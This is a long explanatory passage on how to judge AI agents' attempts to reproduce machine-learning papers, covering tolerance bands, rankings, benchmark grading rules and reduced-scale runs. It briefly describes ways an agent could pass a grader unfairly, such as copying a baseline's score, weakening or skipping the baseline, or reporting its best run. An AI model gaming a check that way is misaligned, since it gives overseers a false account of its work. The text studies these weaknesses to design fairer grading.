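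4. **Center the band on the published score and allow for variation on both sides.** If the published score is a mean of k runs and the attempt reports a mean of m, a 95% band is

   published score ± 1.96 × σ × √(1/k + 1/m)

For single runs of SharpZO with a borrowed standard deviation of 0.76, the band runs from 77.3 to 81.5, which is 2.1 points either side of 79.4. This treats the borrowed value as exact, so the calculation is worth repeating with the smallest and largest plausible values.

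5. **Limit the band to differences that don't matter.** If the paper has a baseline, half the method's lead is a reasonable maximum. For SharpZO, this reduces the band to 1.7 points either side, or 77.7 to 81.1. If the true values are those in the last table, it would accept about 97% of faithful runs and 1% of baseline runs, but also 82% of runs with shortened training.

6. **Decide what happens if the limit is much narrower than the variation requires.** A single run then can't settle the matter. The rule can require a fixed number of further runs and judge the mean of all of them, including the first. If that costs too much, the verdict should be "inconclusive".

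7. **Use a fixed percentage only if there is no usable estimate of the spread.** Check first whether the baseline would pass. For SharpZO, 5% fails this check, while 2% gives a band from 77.8 to 81.0 that excludes the baseline. Without any estimate of the spread, nobody can say how many faithful runs the 2% band would reject, so a result outside it shows only that the numbers differ by more than 2%.

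## Judging comparisons, rankings and trends

A tolerance band applies to one number at a time, but a paper's main claim is often about how several results compare. It may be that method A beats method B, that a gain grows with model size, or that removing one part of a method makes it worse (an experiment that tests this is called an ablation). Salunkhe and colleagues summarize SharpZO's claim as an improvement in tuning models like CLIP, but their target for it is a single accuracy, which involves no comparison.

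*Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes how Cohen and colleagues (2018) distinguished between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. A value is a number, a finding is a relation between numbers, and a conclusion is what the authors infer from the finding. The 2022 paper also cites a review of 34 reproduction studies in language processing, in which only 14.03% of values were reproduced exactly and 59.2% came out worse. These percentages cover only values, so they don't show how many findings were reproduced.

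### When the numbers and the claim disagree

Suppose an agent runs SharpZO and the invented baseline with five seeds each, and gets averages of 77.4 and 74.0. The paper reports 79.42 and 76.0, so both averages are about two points low. SharpZO's average falls outside the 95% band for a mean of five runs, which starts at 77.9, but its lead over the baseline is 3.4 points, the same as in the paper.

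Something that affects both methods equally, such as machine C's different default for resizing images, could produce this pattern. If both sides have the same systematic shift D, it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

(μ_A + D + ε_A) − (μ_B + D + ε_B) = (μ_A − μ_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

The run-to-run variation remains, and it now comes from two sources.

Conversely, when two methods are close, both scores can fall within tolerance while the ranking reverses. Suppose a rival method has a published accuracy of 78.4, about one point below SharpZO, and the tolerance is one point on each score. If an agent measures 78.6 for SharpZO and 79.1 for the rival, both scores pass, but the rival is now ahead. This can happen whenever the two tolerance bands overlap. With a 5% tolerance, SharpZO's band overlaps even with that of ZIP, which scored more than five points lower.

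The LayerNorm Scaling attempt passed even though the new method's advantage over the baseline had almost disappeared. Checking the baseline as well would have shown the problem, because its perplexity was 6.2% below the published value and would have failed the 5% rule that the new method passed.

### How often chance reverses the order

If two methods have a true gap of Δ and each score is the mean of n runs with standard deviation σ, the worse method comes out ahead with probability

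P(reversal) = Φ(−Δ / (σ × √(2/n)))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The next table uses the standard deviation of 0.76 from the SharpZO example.

| True gap | One run each | Five runs each | Ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| 1 point | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2 points | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The wrong-sign rates of up to 44% that Sahu and Pandey estimated were higher because their runs varied far more relative to the gap.

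The published order can be wrong for the same reason. If the paper and the attempt each compare single runs of two methods whose true scores differ by one point, they will pick different winners 29% of the time. An attempt that finds the opposite order is then weak evidence against the claim and weak evidence that the agent made a mistake.

Using the same data splits for both methods can make the comparison more reliable, because a hard split lowers both scores and the difference between them changes less. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that single runs reverse a one-point gap falls from 18% to 9%. Using the same seed may not have this effect, since two different programs can turn the same seed into unrelated random choices.

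Longer rankings are easier to get wrong. If five methods are spaced one point apart, ranking them by single runs gives the correct order only about 40% of the time. With five seeds per method, this rises to about 93%.

### Criteria from weak to strong

A pass rule for a relational claim can ask for anything from the right winner to agreement at every point.

| Criterion | Check | What can still be wrong after a pass |
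|---|---|---|
| Same sign | The measured difference has the same sign as the published one | The advantage may have nearly vanished |
| Same order | All methods rank as they did in the paper | The gaps between them may be the wrong size |
| Share of the gap recovered | Measured gap ÷ published gap exceeds a set share, such as half | The gap may be due to chance |
| Gap distinguishable from zero | The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero | With many runs, a trivial gap can pass |
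| Same curve shape | After removing each curve's average, no point differs by more than a set limit | Every score may be off by the same amount |
| Band at every point | Every score is inside its own tolerance band | Close neighbors may have changed places |

The order from weak to strong is only approximate, since an attempt can meet a later criterion and fail an earlier one.

If two methods are equally good, an attempt will rank them in the published order half the time by luck. For k equally good methods the chance is 1/k!, which is 17% for three, 4% for four and 0.8% for five. Requiring the exact order of many methods will fail faithful attempts, so a rule can use a rank correlation instead. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of methods in the published order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. If two neighbors among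 four methods swap places, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Allowing one such swap raises the chance of passing by luck from 4% to 17%.

**Size of the gap.** The attempt to reproduce LayerNorm Scaling recovered 0.14 of the published 0.97 improvement, or 14%, so a rule that required half would have failed it. This percentage becomes unreliable when the published gap is small. For a one-point gap and single runs, its standard deviation is more than 100 percentage points.

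With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.76 points, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.1 points either side of the measured difference. If the true gap is one point, the measured difference will have the right sign 98% of the time but be statistically significant only about 45% of the time. Requiring significance with so few runs would therefore reject more than half of faithful attempts.

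A reproduced curve can match the original's order and average but not its shape. Suppose a paper reports accuracies of 62, 72 and 79 with 1, 4 and 16 labelled examples per class, and an attempt gets 66, 72 and 75. Both curves rise and average 71, but the endpoints differ by four points, and the total gain is 9 points instead of 17. If the claim is that one method's advantage grows with model size, the comparison should use the advantage at each size. Every point then needs runs of both methods and includes the variation of both.

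Ye and colleagues give credit for a task only if every value in the answer is within tolerance, which suits astrophysics tasks with little room for variation. The same rule applied to ten independent results, each with a 95% band, would pass only about 60% of faithful attempts.

The next table applies some of these rules to SharpZO. It assumes expected accuracies of 79.2 for faithful runs, 78.4 for runs with shortened training and 76.0 for the baseline. The last column is for a method that is no better than the baseline.

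| Rule | Faithful | Shortened training | No advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the baseline, one run each | over 99% | 99% | 50% |
| Beats the baseline, five runs each | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |
| At least half the published lead, one run each | 92% | 74% | 6% |
| At least half the published lead, five runs each | over 99% | 93% | under 1% |
| Within 5% of the published lead, one run each | 12% | 8% | under 1% |
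| Within 5% of the published lead, five runs each | 25% | 3% | under 1% |

A rule that checks only whether the difference has the same sign does not get better at rejecting a useless method with more runs, because one of two equal methods always comes out ahead. Requiring half the original lead solves this problem. None of the rules detects shortened training well, because a method can lose 0.8 points and still comfortably beat the baseline.

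The last two rows apply a rule for single scores to a difference. Five percent of a 3.42-point lead is only 0.17 points, much less than the run-to-run variation. Salunkhe and colleagues let their grader use the 5% default for claims about the size of an improvement, although only one of their 100 targets is such a claim.

### PaperBench's result-match requirements

Starace and colleagues divide PaperBench's checklist items into three types. Code-development items test whether the agent wrote the right code, execution items test whether the code ran, and result-match items test whether the output agrees with the paper. Only 566 of the 8,316 items, about 7%, are result-match items, although their weight in the score depends on their place in each checklist.

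Many of the papers' results are relations between scores, and the checklists can state them that way. One item, for a method that predicts which examples a language model will forget, requires that removing one term "reduces the average F1-score for all model, dataset and fine-tuning setups". (F1 measures classification quality and falls when a program misses true cases or flags false ones.) The item sets no minimum size for the reduction, but the word "all" makes it demanding. If there were ten setups, each with a true drop of one point and scores that varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, single runs would show a drop in all ten only 14% of the time.

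The instructions tell agents that graders will check whether results "match the general trends of the original paper" and will allow "a reasonable margin of error". Neither phrase has a numerical definition, so graders have to interpret them.

In the 2025 experiments, agents earned almost nothing on these items:

| Who made the attempt | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
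| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard setup | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

No agent scored above 1.4% on result match. The models tested are now long out of date, and even at the time their scores were weak evidence of whether they could reproduce a trend. The scripts they submitted ran for 5.5 minutes on average, and the low execution scores suggest that most of the experiments never produced a result to compare.

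Starace and colleagues also tested their grader against human judgments on five papers. Its F1 was 0.94 for result-match items but only 0.72 for code development. The first score is some evidence that a language model can judge loosely worded results, but many of the submissions may have had missing results, which are easy to mark as failures.

The grader doesn't see the source code when it judges a result-match item. It can confirm from the output files that the new method beat the baseline, but it has to rely on other items to establish that the baseline was fair.

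*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a later benchmark that covers several scientific disciplines, also uses a weighted checklist. Its validation items include whether the results quantitatively support the target claim. Each item can earn any score from 0 to 1, so a grader can give partial credit for a trend that appears in only some settings. This records more detail, but the grader must also decide how much credit to give.

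### Measuring both sides

For the 21 RECLAIM papers whose target is to beat a baseline, Salunkhe and colleagues use the same-sign criterion with no minimum margin. They state in their grading rules that 41% against 40% passes. The grader must use the agent's own measurements for both methods "where applicable" and check the baseline's origin as strictly as the new method's. Otherwise an agent could pass by copying the baseline's score, weakening the baseline or never running it.

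The rules let the agent use the authors' released results for the baseline if it runs the new method itself. This saves computing time, but the two scores then come from different machines and software. A systematic shift in the agent's setup affects only one of the scores and no longer cancels out, so the comparison loses one of its main advantages over a single number.

A comparison can fail even when both methods run. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to reproduce Default MoE, a way to train language models that use only some of their parts for each word, its baseline run stopped after 205 training steps because of a time limit the agent had set itself. The agent reported that it had not reproduced the result, and the grader agreed, noting that the baseline was undertrained. Comparing the two final scores without looking at the logs would have given the new method an unfair advantage.

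An ablation can fail because the switch meant to remove a component does nothing. Qwen3.6-27B tested TTPL, a method for finding short routes through 5,000 cities, with one component on and then off. Both runs gave routes 2.8574% longer than the reference, while the paper reports 2.86% with the component and 3.25% without it. The script had parsed "False" as true, so the component was on both times. Getting the same result to four decimal places with a component on and off is a strong sign of this kind of error.

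The released code for LayerNorm Scaling had a similar fault. The program converted the setting's name to lower case and then compared it with a name in capitals, so it never applied the scaling. Anyone who ran the script as released would have compared the baseline with itself. The agent corrected the name and confirmed that the two versions gave different outputs before training.

A measured baseline also helps explain a failure. MiniMax-M2.7 rebuilt a method for classifying images when some classes have few examples. The rebuilt method reached 40.82%, against a published 65.9%, while the agent's version of the paper's simple baseline reached 54.21%, against a published 61.4%. A fault in the parts that both programs share might explain about seven of the 25 missing points. Most of the rest probably came from the agent's version of the new method.

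### Belz's reproducibility assessment

In *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), Anya Belz proposes measuring how closely results agree instead of declaring them reproduced or not. She uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. A corrected version, CV\*, allows for the small number of scores that a reproduction study usually has. With one original score and one reproduction, CV\* is almost the same as the difference between them as a percentage of their average. For SharpZO scores of 79.42 and 77.42, CV\* is about 2.5.

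Later studies in this tradition use a different measure for each type of result. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which reproduces a human evaluation of a tool for detecting translation errors, sets out the first three, and findings form a fourth:

| Type | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| I | A single score | CV\* |
| II | A set of scores | Pearson's correlation |
| III | Labels attached to items | Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance |
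| IV | A finding, such as one system beating another | Whether the reproduction upholds it |

Changes in scores, correlations and pairwise findings should be judged separately, not combined under a single pass rule. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) reran the evaluation of programs that generate text with chosen attributes, such as a topic. The average CV\* was 1.154 for programs that control one attribute and 1.402 for those that control several, so the scores changed slightly even though the code was identical. Every pairwise finding held, and the correlation between old and new scores was above 0.99 for each of the three programs that control several attributes.

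Pearson's correlation between published and reproduced scores is less informative than it looks. It ignores a constant shift, and a large difference between some scores can hide a reversal among others. Suppose three methods have published accuracies of 79.4, 78.4 and 50, and a reproduction attempt gets 78.6, 79.1 and 50. The correlation is 0.999 even though the top two methods have changed places, while Kendall's tau is only 0.33. With only two methods, the correlation must be 1 or −1 unless their scores are tied, so it shows only whether they kept their order.

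CV\* also has a weakness shared by all percentage measures, in that its value depends on how the score is expressed. For the SharpZO scores above, it rises from 2.5 to about 9 if the paper reports error rates instead of accuracies.

Belz sets no pass mark, because normal variation differs so much between fields. She cites coefficients below 10% for enzyme tests and above 300% for some virus measurements. Anyone who needs a verdict must therefore add a threshold. Type IV results have a built-in threshold, but someone still has to decide which findings to count and how to treat those that rest on tiny differences.

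### Signs and sizes in social science

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) compared the signs and sizes of a much larger set of results. They chose 48 papers in economics and political science that human teams had already reproduced. They gave agents the original data and a description of the methods, but not the code or results, and asked them to fill in blank versions of the papers' tables. The original tables contained 5,149 regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another. A program, rather than a language model, checked whether the new values matched the originals.

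The three agents that did best on this measure got the sign right for 85% to 91% of coefficients. But a wrong analysis also gets the sign right about half the time if its errors are random. On that assumption, these agents would have done the analysis correctly for only 70% to 82% of coefficients.

Kohler and colleagues also graded each number by its distance from the original:

| Grade | Difference from the published value |
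|---|---|
| A | up to 2% |
| B | 2% to 20% |
| C | 20% to 40% |
| D | 40% to 60% |
| E | more than 60%, or the wrong sign |
| F | no usable number |

The two measures can disagree. If the published coefficient is 0.10 and the agent gets 0.17, the sign is right but the grade is E. If the published coefficient is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.05 and the agent gets −0.01, the sign is wrong and the grade is also E, although the difference is less than half a standard error. Sign agreement means little when the published estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

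A third measure allows for this by dividing the difference by the original standard error. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the open-source framework OpenCode, came within 1.96 standard errors of the published estimate more than 80% of the time. But these standard errors describe sampling uncertainty, which is a loose limit for a reanalysis of the same data, as it was with the black-hole masses. The result shows that the agent's estimates were usually statistically compatible with the published ones, which is a weaker achievement than carrying out the same analysis.

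### When to judge the relation instead of the number

The main argument for a relational rule is that it tests the paper's claim. Most readers care whether SharpZO beats the alternatives, not whether it scores 79.4 or 77.4 on satellite images. A relation can also hold when a different GPU, library or dataset version changes every score, which makes the rule fairer to an agent working on different hardware. Some trends, however, change with the scale of the experiment.

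However, a relation is easier to satisfy by luck or unequal effort. If an agent reports the best of five runs for the new method but a single run for an equally good baseline, the new method will win five times in six. Tuning the new method's settings more carefully than the baseline's has a similar effect. The pass rule should therefore require the same number of runs, the same summary statistic and the same tuning budget for both methods.

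Relational rules also leave more to the grader, who must decide which baselines matter, how much of a gap must remain and whether one exception breaks a trend. A language model judging whether two curves show the same trend can be as inconsistent as Hans and Bilionis's agent was in choosing rules, unless the pass rule specifies which points to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

A rule that checks both the lead and the scores avoids the worst problems of checking only one. For SharpZO, it could require five runs of each method, a lead at least half as large as the published one, and averages within three points of the published scores for both methods. The attempt that scored two points low for both methods would pass. An attempt with the right accuracy but no lead would fail, as would one with a large lead over a baseline it had badly weakened by mistake.

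## Judging a reproduction run at smaller scale

Many published experiments cost too much to repeat in full. SAI, a project co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed the 168 papers selected for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) by running their code. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), the median cost of reproducing one paper in full was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each. Access can also be an obstacle. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues set out to reproduce 30 highly cited AI studies but dropped eight because they had no practical way to get the data or hardware.

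An agent with a small budget often shrinks the experiment. The result is a reduced-scale reproduction, and the paper may contain no number to compare it with.

### What each saving leaves untested

Using fewer seeds or a random sample of the test cases makes the measurement noisier but leaves the expected accuracy unchanged, so a wider tolerance can allow for the noise. Using a smaller model, less training data or shorter training changes the experiment itself. This shifts the expected result by an amount that nobody knows in advance and that more runs at the small scale don't reveal.

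| Saving | Effect on the expected result | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer seeds | None for a mean, but a best-of-several figure changes | How often training fails or gives an unusual result |
| Fewer test cases | None if the sample is random | Small differences and rare kinds of cases |
| Smaller model | Unknown shift | Whether the effect exists at the published size |
| Less training data | Unknown shift | Whether the advantage survives when data is plentiful |
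| Shorter training | Unknown shift | Anything that happens late in training |
| Substitute model | Unknown shift | Whether the result depended on the original model |
| Released checkpoint instead of training | None | Whether the described training produces such a model |

Taking the first 100 test cases in a file is riskier than drawing 100 at random. Many datasets are sorted by class or difficulty, so the first 100 may all be of one kind.

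### How a smaller test set widens the error

For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the formula for test-set error gives these values:

| Test questions | Standard deviation | 95% range around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72.2 to 87.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5 to 82.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2 to 80.8 |

A hundred times as many questions makes the range ten times narrower.

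A small test set distorts a comparison less if both methods are tested on the same examples. Suppose SharpZO has an accuracy of 79.4% and the invented baseline 76.0%. If each labels its own random 100 images, the baseline will score higher about 28% of the time. If they label the same 100 images, and exactly one method is right on 10% of images, that chance falls to about 14%. With 1,000 shared images, it is under 0.1%. These figures leave out variation between training runs, which a larger test set can't reduce.

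### Evaluating a released checkpoint

Evaluating the authors' checkpoint instead of training a new model can save nearly all the computing time. It tests whether the released model gets the published score under the stated test procedure. That may be the whole experiment if the paper studies how existing models behave, but it leaves out the training itself when the paper is about a training method. ReproBridge therefore accepts a checkpoint for only some of its tasks.

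The tolerance should be much tighter than for a retrained model, because the weights are fixed and differences can come only from the test procedure, rounding and any random sampling of answers. On 8,000 satellite images, a gap of one point means a net change of 80 labels, which needs an explanation. The 95% prediction interval for SharpZO is too wide to flag such a gap, since it allows for new seeds and extends 2.3 points either side.

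Evaluating a released checkpoint can also repeat the paper's mistakes. If test images leaked into the original training data, the checkpoint will reproduce the inflated score exactly. If the authors released the best of ten seeds, matching its score doesn't show how the other nine performed.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Language model developers choose training data by comparing small models. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (weights), with three seeds for each combination. Most of the repeat runs below the largest size stopped a quarter of the way through. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the collection that won at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters.

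At 150 million parameters, the small models' results predicted the right winner in about 80% of pairs, a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.6. The researchers gave every model 100 tokens of text per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run needs about 2% of the compute of the largest ones. For a paper with a single comparison, though, a one in five chance of the wrong answer is high. Close pairs are probably harder to predict than the average pair, and many papers report small improvements.

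Prediction accuracy also depended on the test. Small models predicted the better collection on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with very little computing power, while some other tests remained hard to predict at every size. On two coding tests, the small models solved too few problems for their scores to show which collection was better. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, prediction accuracy rose from little better than guessing to 80%. Two mathematics tests showed no such improvement. A small-scale run may therefore find no difference between two methods only because the test is too hard for small models.

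Other work on training data finds better agreement. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fits a formula to 512 mixtures of text sources, each used to train a model with 1 million parameters. The formula's ranking of 64 mixtures had a correlation of 0.975 with their measured ranking at 1 billion parameters. The correlation is probably this high partly because the formula combines all 512 small runs, which evens out the noise in each. Few reproductions have the resources for that many runs.

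Rankings can also reverse over a much smaller change in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how often to repeat a limited supply of text during training. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. With 80 million, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139 nats, the usual unit of language model loss. Anyone reproducing the larger experiment at less than half its size would have found the opposite result. More seeds would not have helped, because measuring the gap more precisely at 35 million parameters doesn't show how it changes by 80 million.

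Changing a model's scale sometimes preserves the direction of an effect but not its size. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tests whether language models can learn which of two things causes the other, in 50 small artificial worlds. One kind of training made models get the causal direction backwards more often than another did, with both 25 million and 930 million parameters. But the average strength of the models' responses fell by a factor of 4.4 under one kind of training and 2.3 under the other. The results for individual worlds did not carry over. Of 17 worlds that the small model got backwards, the large one got six backwards, about as many as expected by chance. These results had looked stable at the small size, with a correlation of 0.87 across seeds.

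### Two scaling laws that disagreed

The best-known dispute over extrapolating from small runs was about how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger under the first law and about 32 times larger under the second.

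Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law at full scale. They trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on about four times as much text as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. The two used about the same computing power, and Chinchilla did better. They suspected that the earlier study had gone wrong by not matching the learning rate schedule to the length of each run. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end.)

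Two papers from 2024 found other causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues) reproduced the 2020 result, then removed its causes one at a time. The older method left out the computation in the model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. It also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of short runs and did not tune the training settings for each model size. After these three corrections, the exponent agreed with Chinchilla's, and the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected turned out not to be essential. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song) attributed much of the gap to leaving some parameters out of the count while working with small models.

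These errors were all largest in the smallest models, so they changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. A reproduction at several small sizes can have the same errors and still produce a smooth, convincing curve with the wrong slope.

### Why untuned small runs produce false failures

The learning rate that suits a large model may not suit a small one, and two methods may need different learning rates. If an agent shrinks the model and keeps every other setting the same, it can handicap one method more than the other.

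Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed how little it takes. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of the same text collection, one with more of the duplicates removed. At one common learning rate the original version won, and at a slightly higher one the other version did. They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step, which reduces the loss by about

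ηa − ½η²b

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction suits the test data, and b measures how quickly the benefit runs out as the step gets longer. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 6, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 2. With η = 0.05, A reduces the loss by 0.043 and B by 0.038. With η = 0.2, A reduces it by 0.08 and B by 0.12, so changing only the learning rate reverses the ranking.

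The thorough remedy is to tune each method separately at each size. For comparing datasets, Wang, Wu and colleagues propose a method that needs less compute: train the small models with a learning rate far below the usual value, so that the second term hardly matters. Across 23 datasets, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models eight times larger. At the usual learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. This method suits a claim about which dataset is better, but it would be a poor way to reproduce a claim about a new training algorithm, whose advantage may depend on taking large steps.

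### Effects that appear late

A shorter training run can miss effects that are rare or slow to appear. If a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has only about a 10% chance of showing a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 steps. Repeating the short run 30 times would work equally well. But if the failure can't begin until step 5,000, no number of 1,000-step runs will show it.

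How an agent shortens a run also affects the score. If it stops a 100,000-step experiment after 10,000 steps, the learning rate is still high, and the model misses the improvement that usually comes as the rate falls. A run planned for 10,000 steps completes the whole schedule and will usually score better. The difference may matter less for rankings. Magnusson and colleagues found that comparing unfinished runs identified winners as well as comparing finished runs that used the same amount of compute.

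Even one more training step can change which learning rates work best. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights. After one step, the lowest test loss comes from giving the layers different learning rates. After two steps, if the network is wide enough, equal learning rates give a lower test loss than any slightly unequal choice. Participants in a large public reproduction effort later disagreed about exactly when the two-step result holds.

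### The ICML 2026 reproduction challenge

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited the public to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the event ran from July 15 to August 2 and offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. That is less than 0.25% of SAI's median cost per paper. Participants published logbooks with their code, results and a verdict on each of the paper's main claims, and an automated judge graded the logbooks.

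For each claim, a logbook earned two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a "toy" reproduction and none otherwise. Giving full reproductions and full falsifications the same score removed the incentive to agree with the paper. Hugging Face told agents to run at substantial scale wherever feasible. If that was impossible, they had to label the run as a toy and explain what had prevented a full one. Each logbook also needed a table comparing its scope, hardware, computing time, cost and outcome with those of a full reproduction.

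The rules on substitutes were more generous. If a paper used a commercial language model that was not itself the contribution, participants could replace it with an open model of a similar class, and the run still counted as full if they documented the swap. Hugging Face kept the toy label for data subsets, simplified tasks and "models far below the original's class". The rule is practical because companies charge for their models and eventually withdraw them. But it gives the same label to runs on the original model and runs on a substitute, which test different things. If a paper reports that a way of prompting raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, a run on another model can test whether the prompting helps, but not whether either score is correct. A failure may only mean that the other model already did well without the prompting.

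Some toy runs had little connection with the paper. In the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena tried to reproduce a paper about detecting deception in models during training. According to the logbook, the participant gave a finished commercial model five mathematics problems, and it solved two. The participant expected two points, one for each of two claims. The run involved no training and no deception detector, so it was a different experiment, not a smaller version of the paper's. It was also nearly useless as a measure of mathematical ability, because two correct answers out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%.

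*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) is the organisers' account of an effort in which 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). It marked at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Many of the remaining claims were inconclusive because files were missing or the tests were too small.

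Some of the falsifications were real discoveries. Participants found a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different training loss from its theory, and counterexamples that appeared only after long runs. Authors confirmed several of the problems and began making corrections. Other falsifications turned out to be wrong on review.

Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. This count understates how often teams disagree, because a paper with only one logbook can't have a conflict. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, who finished second on the leaderboard, downloaded the verdicts and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of the 267 claims marked as falsified in ProCreations' logbooks, 142 were marked as verified in another participant's. The same language model graded every logbook on whether its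 evidence supported its conclusion, so two opposite conclusions could both pass.

The commenter also traced the 58-point gap between first and second place almost entirely to claims that ProCreations had tested only at toy scale or left inconclusive. The ranking at the top of the leaderboard therefore mostly reflected who had completed more full-scale tests.

### Two verdicts on Corollary 5.6

One of the 405 conflicts concerns when equal learning rates are locally best after two steps, the subject of Corollary 5.6 in the paper by Pang and colleagues. The combined learning rate of the two layers is 2h^α, where h is the network's width and α (alpha) controls how fast the rate grows with width. According to the commenter, the corollary covers α up to and including 2/3.

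ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 widths. Equal learning rates were locally the worst choice every time, and the judge accepted this as a falsification. Another participant, AceVikings, tested α = 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 at three widths and found that equal rates were locally best. The claim failed at α = 0.66, but AceVikings attributed this to slow convergence, meaning the networks were not yet wide enough. The judge accepted that logbook as a verification, and both verdicts stood.

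A short calculation suggests that both participants measured correctly. In the paper's three-layer network with equal learning rates, if only the largest terms are kept, two training steps bring the prediction to about

4h^(α−1) + 4h^(3α−2)

times the correct value. For a given combined rate, equal rates move the prediction furthest. They are therefore locally best while this factor is below 1 and the network still undershoots, and locally worst once the factor is above 1 and it overshoots.

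- At α = 0.5, a width of 100 gives a factor of 0.8, so the claim holds in quite small networks.
- At α = 0.66, the factor does eventually fall below 1, but only at widths above 10³⁰, which no computer could test.
- At α = 2/3, the second term equals 4 at every width, so the claim fails however wide the network is.

AceVikings was therefore right about slow convergence at 0.66, and ProCreations was right that the claim fails at the endpoint, 2/3. Experiments of any practical size look the same at both values, even though in the limit the claim holds at 0.66 and fails at 2/3, so more runs could not have settled the dispute. A useful verdict would have given the range, for example "holds at the tested values up to 0.5, fails at 2/3".

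### What a small-scale success or failure shows

A successful small-scale run shows that the method can be built from its description and that the effect exists under at least one set of conditions. It does not reproduce the published number. How much it supports the full-scale claim depends on how reliably that kind of result holds at larger scale.

The 80% figure from *DataDecide* gives a rough idea of how much a small run should change our confidence in a claim. If a paper's claim that A beats B has an 80% chance of being true at full scale, and a small run has an 80% chance of agreeing with the full-scale truth whether or not the claim is true, then a small run that finds A ahead raises the claim's probability to 94%. One that finds B ahead lowers it only to 50%. A small-scale failure is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it falls far short of refuting the claim. The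 numbers would be different for other kinds of claim, and an 80% agreement rate is probably too optimistic for close comparisons.

A failed small-scale run has more possible explanations than a successful one. The effect may need a larger model or longer training, the settings may not suit the smaller scale, the test may be too hard for small models, or the agent may have made a mistake. The paper may also be wrong. Reproducing a known baseline result at the same small scale helps rule out a faulty setup, but not the other explanations.

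Some small-scale failures are conclusive. If a claim covers every model size, or a theorem covers every width, one valid counterexample at any scale refutes it. A failure also counts in full if the paper reports a result for the small configuration itself. But if a paper claims that an ability appears only in large models, failing to find it in a small one is what the claim predicts.

### A procedure for reduced-scale runs

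1. Look for a small configuration that the paper itself reports, as the RECLAIM researchers did. Appendices often have results for smaller models or single datasets, and the usual pass rules apply to them.

2. If there is none, save first on things that only add noise. Calculate how many test cases and seeds it takes to detect the published effect, and cut down to that number but no further. Shrink the model, the data or the training only if the cost is still too high.

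3. Run at least two sizes, with both methods at each and equal tuning for both. This is mainly a way to notice a shrinking or growing gap. It is a weak basis for calculating the full-scale result, since none of the eight extrapolation methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried chose better than a simple ranking at one size with the same computing power.

4. Write down the expected result before the run, along with the results that would count as a failure and those that would settle nothing. If the paper shows how the effect changes with size, the prediction can follow that trend. Otherwise it may have to be as loose as "A leads by at least one point at both sizes, and the lead shrinks by less than half".

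5. State the scale in the verdict itself, so that nobody can quote the result without it.

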